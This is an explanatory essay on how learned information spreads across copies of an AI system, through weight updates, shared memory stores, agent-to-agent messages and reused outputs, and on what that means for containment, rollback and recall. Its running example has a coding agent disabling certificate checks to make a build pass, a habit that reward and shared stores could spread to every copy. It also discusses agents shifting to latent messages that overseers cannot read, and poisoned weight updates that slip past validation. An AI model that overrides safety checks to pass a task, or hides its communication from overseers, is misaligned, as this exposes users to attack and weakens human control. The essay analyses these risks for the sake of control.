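# Rapid sharing of learned information across copies of an AI system, and what it means for control

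## What copies of an AI system share and how information moves between them

A chatbot or coding assistant with millions of users is one trained network running many times over. Its developer trains the network once, at great expense, then runs as many copies as it has computers for. The copies start out identical, but each handles its own conversation or task, and some pick up things the others lack, such as a fact about a customer's software or a trick for getting past a failed check. People spread such things by talking and teaching. Copies of an AI system have additional channels, some of which can reach every copy at once, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has contrasted these channels with the slowness of human speech. Mistakes and bad habits can spread the same way. Anyone who has to contain a fault in such a system, or take it out of service, needs to know what the copies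 share and how information moves between them.

### One set of weights, many copies

A model is a trained network, defined by its architecture (how its parts connect) and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which hold what the model has learned). According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor, has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). In training, a computer runs the model on some data, works out the gradient (the small changes to the weights that would reduce the model's error on that data), applies it and repeats. Developers save the weights at intervals as checkpoints, which they can deploy to users or return to later.

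Running one instance of a model takes far less hardware than training the model. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, while each running instance needs only a few dozen.

*Vesta* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for serving many users, in which a scheduler sends each request to one of many groups of chips, each holding a full replica of the weights. Each replica advances all its active requests together, one token each per step, and admits new requests as old ones finish. Every request has its own cache of intermediate results, as *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) explains, so the answers draw on the same weights but on separate text.

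A copy is one running instance of a model with its own input, and copies of the same version have identical weights. Many copies can run at once. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models produced 168 billion tokens in a single day at an average speed of 20 to 22 tokens a second. If that is the speed each user saw, roughly 90,000 answers were in progress at any moment. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models were equivalent to about 7 million "digital workers", counting only tasks that the models could already do. It based this on a comparison of the tokens the models process daily with the number a person gets through in a day of reading, thinking and writing.

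Copies of an AI system differ in their context, the text and other input each is currently working from. Anthropic's *Context windows* calls this a "working memory", distinct from the training data, and gives a maximum of one million tokens for the company's current models. The context is lost when the run ends unless somebody saves it. Even within a conversation, the model retains nothing from one message to the next. Anthropic's developer interface is stateless, so the developer's program normally sends the whole conversation again each time.

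Serving systems share caches between requests, and this can look like memory. *Vesta* describes caches that any machine in a cluster can fetch, so the system does not have to process the same opening text twice. This saves computation but gives the second copy no information that was not already in its own input.

### Why telling one copy does not tell the rest

Production assistants "overwhelmingly" keep their weights frozen while people use them and rely on saved text instead, according to *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026). Retraining a large model after every session would be prohibitively expensive, and adjusting it on a handful of recent interactions tends to erode its general abilities, according to *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026). So when a user corrects an assistant on Monday, the correction changes only one context. The copy that answers the same user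 on Tuesday has the same weights and may well repeat the error, unless the correction reaches it some other way.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has a compact notation for this. Write θ for the weights, s for whatever the system saves outside them (notes, files, instructions) and e for the experience of one session. Learning is then an update U that takes θ, s and e and returns new values of θ and s. With frozen weights,

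U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′),

so that only the saved material changes. If nobody saves anything, s stays the same too, and the session leaves no trace in the system.

Agents lose the most information. An agent is a copy with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a task in many steps and may learn a lot along the way. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual agent as one that finishes its task, resets and discards whatever it learned.

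### Four routes, followed through one example

Suppose a coding agent is building a company's web application, and the build keeps failing because a bug in the package installer makes it reject a valid security certificate. After forty minutes, the agent finds a setting that makes the installer skip certificate checks, and the build succeeds. The workaround is useful but unsafe, because those checks stop an attacker from supplying a tampered package, and nobody has noticed the risk yet. When the run ends, the discovery is lost with the context unless one of four routes carries it beyond the run.

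The developer can spread what copies learn by updating the weights they share. It gathers records of many sessions, scores how well the actions in them turned out, uses the scores to compute a gradient, updates the weights with it, tests the new checkpoint and loads it onto every server. This is one form of pooling, which means combining what several copies learned so that all of them have it. Cursor does this unusually fast. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that new checkpoints come as often as every five hours.

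One session is a tiny share of the billions of tokens used in training, so the new weights may not retain the exact setting. But if many sessions earn a reward for getting builds through with the checks off, the weights may carry a broader disposition to disable checks whenever a build fails, and copies that never touch this installer will have it too. Weights can also hold plain facts when training aims at them. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* tested a model that trained overnight on the day's conversations. It retained 80.4% of the knowledge in them, compared with 36.8% after three rounds of summarising the context. Such facts are harder to find afterwards. Ding and colleagues note that a weight matrix has no separate entry for each memory that could be deleted. Among the systems they reviewed for storing memories in weights, they found none that could trace a behaviour to one update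 and reverse only that update.

A **shared store** is any memory, file area, skill library or message board that several copies can read or write. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's memory into three processes: formation (turning what happened into candidate entries), evolution (merging, correcting or dropping entries) and retrieval.

The code-hosting company GitHub runs one for its Copilot agents. In the design GitHub (2026) describes, an agent that finds something worth keeping writes an entry with a subject, a fact, a reason and references to the lines of code that support it. When another agent starts work in the same repository (the collection of files for one project), the system puts the most recent entries into its context, along with an instruction to check the cited lines before relying on an entry. The installer workaround would reach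 the next agent at the start of its session.

In GitHub's trial, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had the memory store and 83% when it didn't. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) isolates the mechanism more cleanly. Its sandbox project had two interchangeable login modules, and only a note from an earlier session recorded which one the team had approved. Agents in a fresh session always repeated the mistake of using the unapproved module when they lacked the note, and never did when they had it. In *REM* (2026), however, stored experience helped coding agents of middling ability but lowered the strongest agents' scores by several points. That study ran each condition only once.

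GitHub also planted false entries that cited irrelevant or missing code, and reports that agents caught and corrected them in every test case. That check would probably not catch the installer workaround, because it tests whether an entry matches the code, and an entry recommending the unsafe setting would match once the build file contains that setting.

How far an entry spreads depends on who can read the store. GitHub confines repository facts to one repository, lets its owners review and delete them, and removes any that go unused for 28 days. The store has been on by default for individual paying subscribers since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). The design in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) shares more widely, pooling experience across users while keeping each user's personal memory separate. *Learning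 on the Job* (2026) found that stores built by one model also helped other models, so a note can stay useful after the model that wrote it is replaced.

One copy can send messages directly to another. In *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, Anthropic describes an experimental feature of its coding tool in which a lead copy starts several teammates, each with its own context that doesn't include the lead's conversation. A teammate that finds a workaround can write to any other by name, and the program puts the text in the recipient's mailbox, a file on the user's computer. Each message goes to only one teammate, so telling five teammates takes five messages.

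When one Claude Code session messages another, the recipient gets a sentence or two and does not see the failed attempts behind it, even if the sender spent forty minutes on them. Claude Code labels the message as coming from another session and does not let one teammate consent on the user's behalf. People can open the mailbox files while the team is working, but the program clears the team's shared directory when the session ends.

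**Outputs as training data.** Developers often train later versions partly on text that earlier ones produced. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a harmless example in which OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality had scored creature metaphors higher. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", yet during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses without it. OpenAI attributes this partly to the reuse of outputs with the habit as training examples, and it found many such outputs in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. The case makes this route plausible, but OpenAI did not report how much of the spread came from the reused text and how much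 from the reward itself.

The workaround would spread this way if the developer saved transcripts of successful builds as training examples for its next model. This could happen without anyone intending to teach the setting or noticing it in the transcripts. This route and the sending of new weights both end in a new checkpoint, and the boundary between them is not sharp. They differ in purpose, since pooling is meant to transfer what copies learned, while reusing outputs also passes on whatever else they contain.

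Information can also travel by more than one route. An agent may read the workaround in a store and pass it to two teammates, and all three may then produce transcripts that enter a training set. But copies with identical weights that meet the same broken installer may each find the same setting independently, so similar behaviour does not prove that information moved between them. If an attacker then exploits that setting everywhere at once, the result is a correlated failure, in which many copies fail in the same way at the same time because they share a cause.

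### Containment, rollback and recall

Once the company learns that the setting is unsafe, its options depend on where the workaround has spread. Containment means keeping a copy, or something it has learned, within limits set by the people responsible. Examples include GitHub's one-repository rule and, in one of Claude Code's modes, a classifier that reviews each message between agents before delivery.

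Rollback means replacing a deployed version with an earlier checkpoint. It undoes all changes made to the weights since that checkpoint, including improvements, but doesn't affect anything stored outside the weights. If the workaround is in a shared store, the restored model will read it at the start of the next session and may use it again.

Recall is a larger job because it means taking a system, or something it has learned, out of use everywhere it has spread. Recalling the workaround would cover the checkpoint, the store entry, any summary that drew on the entry, the contexts of agents still running, the transcripts waiting for training and the build files where agents have already written the setting. Ding and colleagues found that deletion usually edits one representation of a record and leaves derived copies in place. Only 27 of their 435 works offered any form of rollback, even though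 they use the word more broadly, to include restoring a stored fact, undoing a half-finished task and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. The works were mostly research papers, and companies may have tools they have not published.

A fix for a learned habit can come too late to keep it out of a new model, as happened with the habit OpenAI's models had of mentioning goblins. The company retired the personality and removed the reward linked to the habit, and it filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI then added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt to suppress mentions of the creatures, which contained the habit without changing the model's weights.

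### The routes compared

| Route | Delay | Copies reached | What it carries | Visibility to people | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | About five hours at Cursor; elsewhere, until the next release | Every copy of the new version | Skills and dispositions; facts if training targets them | Low: people see the release but cannot read the change | Rollback, at the cost of later improvements |
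| Shared store | Until the next session or the next reading | Every copy with access, sometimes of other models too | Facts and written skills | High if people can open the entries and do so | Deleting the entry and everything derived from it |
| Direct messages | Until the recipient reads the message | Named recipients, and anyone they tell | Facts and instructions, without the experience behind them | High while logs last | Correcting or stopping each recipient, and clearing what it saved |
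| Outputs as training data | Until a later version ships; months in OpenAI's case | Every copy of the later version, and any other model trained on the same text | Dispositions and style; also skills and facts | Low: people may notice only after release | Filtering the data and retraining, or rollback to a version without the trait |

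## The theoretical argument that digital copies can pool what they learn

Most of the theory about shared learning concerns updates to a model's weights, because an update can in principle let every copy learn something from what every other copy has seen. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, bases much of his argument that digital systems may overtake human intelligence on this possibility. Part of his argument correctly describes how developers already train models. The rest is a forecast about deployed copies, which is harder to assess.

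### Hinton's case for digital minds

Hinton (2023) compared digital and biological intelligence in *Two Paths to Intelligence*, a July keynote to computational linguists. Later that year, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he set out an argument that starts from hardware and that he has hardly changed since. Digital chips use a lot of energy and must be manufactured very precisely, but this lets the same model run identically on any number of machines. A brain uses far less power because it exploits the peculiarities of its own tissue. What it learns fits only that tissue and dies with it, so Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal".

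A mortal machine can pass on its knowledge only if a younger machine learns to imitate its outputs. People do this through education, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Identical digital models can share what they learn faster. Thousands of them can each study a different dataset, work out how their weights should change, and average the changes. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In talks he has compared it to a thousand students who each take a different university course and all end up knowing what was taught in every course.

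Digital models can also learn by imitation, and Hinton helped to develop the usual method. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which he wrote with two colleagues, trains a small model on the probabilities that a large one assigns to every possible answer. Suppose the large model is given a handwritten 2 and scores it 10 for being a 2, 4 for being a 3 and 1 for being a 7. The standard conversion, in which a score z counts in proportion to e^z, gives the 3 a probability of about 0.25% and the 7 about 0.01%, too little to affect the small model's training. If the developer first divides the scores by a "temperature" of 5, the probabilities become 68%, 21% and 11%. The small model can then learn that this particular 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, which it could not learn from the label "2" alone.

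In a mid-2026 interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, Hinton said he had always believed that AI would become smarter by working more like the brain, until he realised what digital copies could do. In another excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he called the averaging "very democratic" and estimated that copies with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits.

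His latest remarks focus more on agents talking to each other. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports him saying that people dismissed this as science fiction a few years ago, "and it's all happened". In November 2026 he told the American broadcaster PBS that agents still talk mostly in English, which people can read, but that this was changing quickly. 观察者网 published a Chinese translation of the interview in *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026).

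Averaging and talking need separate evidence. Averaging happens every day during training, when many chips hold identical copies of a network, read different parts of a dataset the developer has already collected, and combine their gradients after each step. Agents that talk to each other are usually deployed copies with fixed weights, and they share information roughly as people do, only faster. Hinton acknowledges the gap in remarks quoted by the business-software company Workday, where he says that current models lack "fast weights", connections that could adapt while the model is working. His argument therefore explains very well why a chatbot knows so much on the day of its release, but it does not establish that a million deployed copies pool what they learn afterwards.

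### Earlier versions of the idea

Years before chatbots existed, writers on the future of AI described copies that share what they learn, though they mostly had other mechanisms in mind. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce the workings of a particular human brain. An owner could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them all, build the next generation from the best performers and delete the rest. The copies are never merged, so if a thousand of them took a thousand courses, the owner would keep the best student and lose what the others had learned. Averaging the copies would keep something from each.

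Shulman also saw saved copies as a means of control. An emulation's loyalties might drift with experience, so its owner could replace it after a short period of work with a fresh copy of a state that had already passed testing. He suggested that a country could similarly admit emulations as treaty inspectors, with little fear that they would carry its secrets home, if they regularly went back to a saved state. Both kinds of reset contain the emulations by preventing learning from accumulating, so an organisation that pools everything its copies learn gives up that protection.

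Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, argued that if skills come in self-contained modules, one digital mind could master a skill and give the module to all the others. He also expected copies to misunderstand each other less than people do, because people attach somewhat different concepts to the same words, while copies would have nearly identical concepts. Sotala noted that most of this depends on digital minds being easy to understand and modify.

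Today's models meet half of that condition. Developers can easily modify the weights but understand them poorly, and skills aren't stored in separate modules that someone could extract. Averaging avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing what any given weight does. But without that knowledge, the people who apply an update can't tell by inspecting it what the model will learn.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed memory sharing among ten advantages of digital intelligence. AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases at intervals, so that each would have whatever any of them had learned in the past hour. These databases are closer to a shared store than to Hinton's averaged weights. Sharing memories this way would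 require a common format, which he did not expect early brain emulations to have. For language models, ordinary text serves as the common format.

### What averaging does to the weights

The rule for one step of pooled training is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(1/N)Σg_i.

Here w(t) is the full list of weights at step t, N is the number of copies, g_i is the gradient that copy i computes from its own data, and η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step. The minus sign is there because, by mathematical convention, a gradient points towards greater error, and training moves the weights the other way.

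N copies that follow this rule learn as a single learner would. Suppose each copy has b examples, and let L_i(w) be copy i's average error on its examples. The average error over all Nb examples is L(w) = (1/N)ΣL_i(w). The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the gradient of L is (1/N)Σg_i, which is the quantity in the rule. A single learner with all Nb examples would therefore take the same step. Every copy applies that step to the same weights, so the copies remain identical and the same argument applies to the next step.

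The proof requires all the copies to compute their gradients at the same weights. Hinton describes averaging weight changes rather than gradients, but the two are equivalent after one step of plain gradient descent, since each copy's change is −ηg_i. Copies that have trained separately for a long time no longer have the same weights, so the proof does not cover averaging them.

Pooling can lose some of what the copies learn, as an example with a two-weight model shows. Both copies start at (0.50, 0.50), with a learning rate of η = 0.1. Copy A computes the gradient (−2, 3) and copy B computes (−4, −3).

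| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Copy A after learning alone | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Copy B after learning alone | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Average gradient | −3 | 0 |
| Both copies after pooling | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Both copies' changes raise the first weight, so it rises after pooling. Their changes to the second weight are in opposite directions and cancel, leaving it the same. This is often a benefit, because such differences may be accidents of the data, which averaging removes. But suppose A had correctly learned that its customer wants short answers, and B that its customer wants long ones. Pooling would then erase what each had learned. A large network can eventually learn both preferences if something in the input distinguishes the customers, though it may need many more examples.

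Using N copies also doesn't make the model learn N times as much per step, even though they supply N times the data. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of N, so 100 copies cut it to a tenth and 10,000 copies to a hundredth. Once the direction of the step is accurate, more copies hardly improve it, and the model still has to take its steps one after another.

Averaging dilutes rare discoveries the most. Suppose the agent that found the installer workaround was one of 1,000 copies, and nothing in the other 999 sessions was relevant to it. Its gradient would enter the average at a thousandth of its strength. Developers often raise η when they add copies, which partly offsets the dilution, but the rule still favours whatever many copies have in common. This gives some protection against a bad habit that one copy stumbles on, but not against a habit that the reward encourages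 in all of them, which enters every copy at full strength and can lead to a correlated failure.

### Patel's argument about copies that learn on the job

The argument so far assumes that the copies have learned something worth averaging. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks current systems fall short of this. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending over a hundred hours on small AI tools for his own production work and finding that, unlike his human editors, they never improved with practice. A user can rewrite the instructions, but he compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next one. No pupil would learn to play that way, however good the notes. He had also seen Claude Code undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because a summary had omitted the reason for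 it.

Patel expects the problem to be solved eventually, and pooling is central to what he thinks would follow. Copies would learn while doing different jobs across the economy, and unlike human workers they could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies". In effect, one AI would be learning every job in the world. He thinks such a system might soon become a superintelligence even if its algorithms didn't improve any further. In June 2025 he estimated a 50% chance that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032, and he expected flawed early versions to appear well before then.

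Patel's earlier essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, describes how the merging could work. A central AI runs a company, sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn. Rather than rely on plain averaging, it could use written summaries, direct edits to its weights or latent representations (the internal numbers a network computes with, passed on without being put into words). The essay describes "perfect knowledge transfer", but Patel gave the overall picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

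Researchers disagree about how hard the missing step is. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company to build agents that learn continuously. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports Sutton's view that catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills as a network learns new ones, is "totally curable". Patel was less hopeful. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called it "super implausible" that automated researchers could solve the problem while lacking a child's ability to learn. That objection looks weaker now that AI does so much of the research. 观察者网 reports Hinton saying in his November interview that AI writes nearly all of Anthropic's code and has made research there much faster.

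Copies that learn on the job can't necessarily merge what they learn. If they adapt their own weights for months in different workplaces, those weights diverge and the proof above no longer applies. Their lessons will sometimes conflict, as with the two customers. Employers may also refuse to let a supplier pool what a copy learned from their confidential work, and GitHub's rule that repository facts stay in one repository suggests that suppliers already expect this. Patel's conclusion requires continual learning, a way to merge what is learned and permission to merge it, but his essays are mostly about continual learning.

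### The bandwidth comparison

Hinton has said that digital copies can share information billions of times more efficiently than people can. The arithmetic is easy to check. A model with 10^12 weights, about the size of Cursor's Composer 2.5, stored at 16 bits per weight, comes to 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A fast data-centre link carries 400 gigabits a second, so the transfer takes

1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 4 × 10^11 = 40 seconds.

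*Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency* (Christophe Coupé and colleagues, 2019) compared 17 languages and found that speakers convey about 39 bits a second on average. Languages with faster speech tend to carry less information per syllable, so information rates are similar across languages. At 39 bits a second, the contents of the 40-second transfer would take about 13,000 years to say aloud. The link is ten billion times faster than speech, which is consistent with Hinton's claim.

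Forty seconds is a rough figure. Averaging roughly doubles the traffic, because the copies must send their changes as well as receive the result. But a model this large is spread over many chips with their own links, which shortens the transfer. The exact number hardly matters because other steps take far longer. At Cursor, where a new checkpoint can take five hours, 40 seconds would be about 0.2% of the cycle.

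### Bits sent and knowledge gained

Copies probably learn less from each other than the number of bits they transmit would imply. A weight takes up 16 bits, but experiments suggest that it holds much less knowledge. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on invented biographies so that they could calculate exactly how much information the facts contained. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, even when each weight took up only 8 bits. John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from, and measured about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision from 16 bits to 32 raised capacity only from about 3.5 bits per weight to 3.8.

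Both groups worked with far smaller models, but if those figures hold at 10^12 weights, the whole network can store between 2 and 3.6 trillion bits. That is between an eighth and a little under a quarter of the bits needed to send the weights. Hinton's estimate of a trillion bits is closer to the network's storage capacity than to the amount of traffic.

This total covers everything the model has ever learned, and one update adds only a small fraction of it. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. A model is therefore unlikely to retain a fact that appears in a single session unless the developer deliberately repeats it in training.

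Rewards carry less still. If a session passes with probability p, its result conveys at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when passing and failing are equally likely. At a 90% pass rate it is 0.47 bits and at 99% it is 0.08, because a result that everyone expected tells the developer little. An agent may work for forty minutes, try a dozen approaches, and earn a single bit at the end. A million such sessions yield at most a million bits, which a person could speak in about seven hours. Sending the updated weights would take 16 million bits of traffic for every bit of reward.

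That comparison somewhat understates what pooling can convey. A developer who scores fifty actions separately in each session can get up to fifty bits from it, and training directly on the transcripts can convey error messages and other facts that rewards don't contain. But when the model learns only from whether each session passed or failed, it gets at most one bit per session, and adding copies helps only by adding results.

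The small numbers aren't reassuring. H(p) limits how much information the reward can provide, but even one bit can have a large effect when the model already has the relevant ability. The network probably learned from its original training text that an installer can skip certificate checks. A run of passing builds only has to make it more likely to use that setting, and a few bits could be enough to do that across every copy.

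### If the copies share only text

Deployed copies mostly exchange text, through messages and shared stores, so the ten-billionfold advantage does not apply to them. From experiments in the early 1950s, Claude Shannon estimated that written English carries roughly 1 bit of information per letter. A token averages about four letters, so it carries about 4 bits. At the 20 to 22 tokens a second that DeepSeek reported, a copy writes 80 to 90 bits a second, about twice the rate of speech.

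Switching from English to a private code would help less than one might expect. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, no code can carry more than about 17 bits per token, or about 370 bits a second at DeepSeek's speed, which is less than ten times the rate of speech. Latent representations could carry much more. One list of 8,000 numbers at 16 bits each comes to 128,000 bits, though, as with weights, the useful content could be far smaller. People couldn't read such messages, which is the prospect Hinton raised in his remark about English. A footnote in Patel's essay on automated firms suggests that companies may prefer tokens anyway, because having to be brief forces the sender to work out what matters.

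The copies gain most in reading. Speeds vary a great deal, but suppose a serving system takes in 10,000 tokens a second. It would fill a one-million-token context in 100 seconds. That is 40,000 bits a second, or about a thousand times the rate of speech. Any number of copies can also read the same text at once. If a person sends a note to a thousand colleagues, most of them won't read it, whereas a program can put the note in every copy's context. Because the copies share the same weights, they are likely to take it in much the same way, as Sotala expected.

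| What the copies share | Bits | Time to speak it at 39 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights, as sent | 16 trillion | 13,000 years |
| What those weights can store | 2 to 3.6 trillion | 1,600 to 2,900 years |
| A full context of a million tokens | 4 million | 28 hours |
| Pass-or-fail results of a million sessions | 1 million at most | 7 hours |
| A 500-token note | 2,000 | 51 seconds |

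Context size then becomes the bottleneck. If a million copies each wrote a 500-token note after a session, the notes would fill 500 contexts of a million tokens. No copy could read them all at once, so some program or person would have to select and summarise them, and the first detail they cut might be the one that would have saved Patel's optimisation.

How much this matters depends on what the copies are trying to share. Skills such as playing the saxophone or sensing what a particular editor will like seem to need practice and changed weights, and notes capture only part of them. The installer workaround, however, is a single line of 20 tokens. A copy could write it in a second, and any other copy could use it the next time it checked the store. If the copies relied on weight updates at Cursor's pace, the same discovery would take hours to reach them and might not reach them at all.

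## Trials and products that pool learning through weights

The proof that many copies learn like a single learner holds only if they combine their gradients after every step. Chips in one data centre can do this, but phones, robots and data centres in different regions usually can't because their connections are slow or unreliable. Engineers instead let these copies train separately for a while and then combine their weights. This works better than the theory guarantees, but it can go wrong when the copies see different data or train separately for too long. Cursor and the builders of recent robot fleets avoid the problem by pooling records of what the copies did and training one model on all the records.

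### Federated averaging

Phones hold text and photographs that could improve a model, but their owners would not want to upload them. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed leaving the data on the phones. Each phone trains its own copy of the model and sends back only the updated weights. One round of their algorithm, federated averaging, works as follows.

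1. A server picks a random fraction of the phones and sends them the current weights.
2. Each phone trains its copy on its own data, making E passes through them in batches of B examples. A phone with n_k examples therefore makes E × n_k/B updates.
3. The phones upload their new weights.
4. The server averages the uploads, counting each phone in proportion to its number of examples, and starts the next round from the result.

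If phone k returns the weights w_k, and the phones hold n examples between them, the new weights are

w = Σ(n_k/n)w_k.

If each phone makes one pass over its data in a single batch, it takes one training step, and the method is equivalent to averaging gradients. With more passes, each phone does more training per upload. This suits phones, which have computing power to spare but rarely upload faster than a megabyte a second. McMahan and colleagues found that federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than combining the phones' gradients after every step.

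"Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data" assumes that phones take part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, which affects whose data the model learns from and when. Speakers of American and British English, for example, tend to charge their phones at different hours. Keeping the data on the phone does not fully protect privacy. If the model counts words, an update can reveal exactly which words the owner typed.

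### Why copies drift apart

One person's messages are a poor sample of everyone's, so each copy moves towards weights that suit its own data. The longer it trains alone, the further it moves. The average of the copies' weights may therefore be some way from the weights that would work best on everyone's data.

A model with a single weight w is enough to show this. Suppose phone A's error is 0.5w², which is lowest at w = 0, and phone B's is 4.5(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. B's error rises nine times as steeply, so the average of the two errors is lowest at 0.9, close to B's preferred value. If the phones average after every step, they settle there. But if each trains until it has finished, A returns 0 and B returns 1, and the average is 0.5. More rounds don't help, because each phone goes straight back to its own favourite. With a learning rate of 0.1, the results are:

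| Steps between averages | Weight the phones settle on | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

A gradient shows how steeply the error rises, but most of that information is lost by the time a phone has finished training. The server receives only the value that best fits each phone's data, 0 for phone A and 1 for phone B.

Large networks usually do much better than this. Many settings of their weights work about equally well, so copies trained on different data can often improve without changing the same weights in opposite directions.

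### DiLoCo and its successors

Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted federated averaging to language models so that poorly connected data centres could train one model together. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) starts several workers, each a cluster of chips, from the same weights. Each worker trains on its own share of the data for H steps, typically 500, and then sends back the difference between its starting weights and its current ones. The system averages these differences and treats the average as a gradient. It applies this gradient with momentum, so that each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones, and sends the new weights to all the workers. Plain averaging, without momentum, performed poorly.

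In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million weights. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, so lower is better). Ordinary synchronous training with the same amount of data and computation reached 15.30, although it communicated 500 times as often. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Douillard and colleagues also tested for drift by sorting the training text into clusters of similar material and giving each worker a different cluster. The model learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good as one whose workers all trained on the same random mixture.

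Training becomes less efficient as workers are added. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one worker to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. The figure comes from a study of how DiLoCo behaves at different sizes, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same quality, though this is a long extrapolation from eight workers.

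In the original DiLoCo, every worker still has to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this wait. Its method divides the weights into 24 fragments. At each step, a central program collects one fragment from whichever workers are ready, merges the versions and sends the result back while training continues. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, so that one fails about every 26 seconds, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 58% for conventional training that reorganises itself around failures. Models trained with the two methods scored about the same on text and image tests. However, the workers in the new method hold slightly different weights at any given moment, and one that returns after a failure starts with out-of-date weights.

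The same researchers found that merging too soon lowers performance. They trained a model on chips of different speeds. When the central program merged as soon as any one worker was ready, the model averaged 25.7% on image tasks. Waiting briefly for other workers raised the average to 37.0%, close to the 37.6% from waiting for all eight.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), which announced the method, reports that Google used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In Google's simulations, training across eight data centres needed 0.84 gigabits a second with the new method and 198 with the old one.

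### Training over the open internet

Some groups have gone further and let strangers take part. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, using ordinary internet connections and participants who could join or leave at any time. The participants synchronised every 30 steps and sent only a small part of what had changed. Out of every 4,096 values, a participant sends the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Sending everything at 32 bits per value would take

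4,096 × 32 ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

times as much data. With an exchange only every 30 steps, the total saving is about 4,400-fold compared with sending full gradients at every step. Participants add most of what they leave out to their next update, so a small but persistent change is eventually sent.

To reduce the risk of accepting weight updates from strangers, Lidin and colleagues use a program that applies a sample of the updates and measures whether the model then predicts text better. It penalises participants whose updates help more on random text than on the text they were assigned, because this suggests that they copied somebody else's work. It also rescales the updates so that no single large one dominates. These checks guard against useless contributions and crude sabotage, but they would probably miss an update that helped with ordinary text and also planted a behaviour for rare situations,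 because the test text would be unlikely to include such a situation.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. These results show that the method works at this size, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so roughly matching it does not bring internet training close to the best current models.

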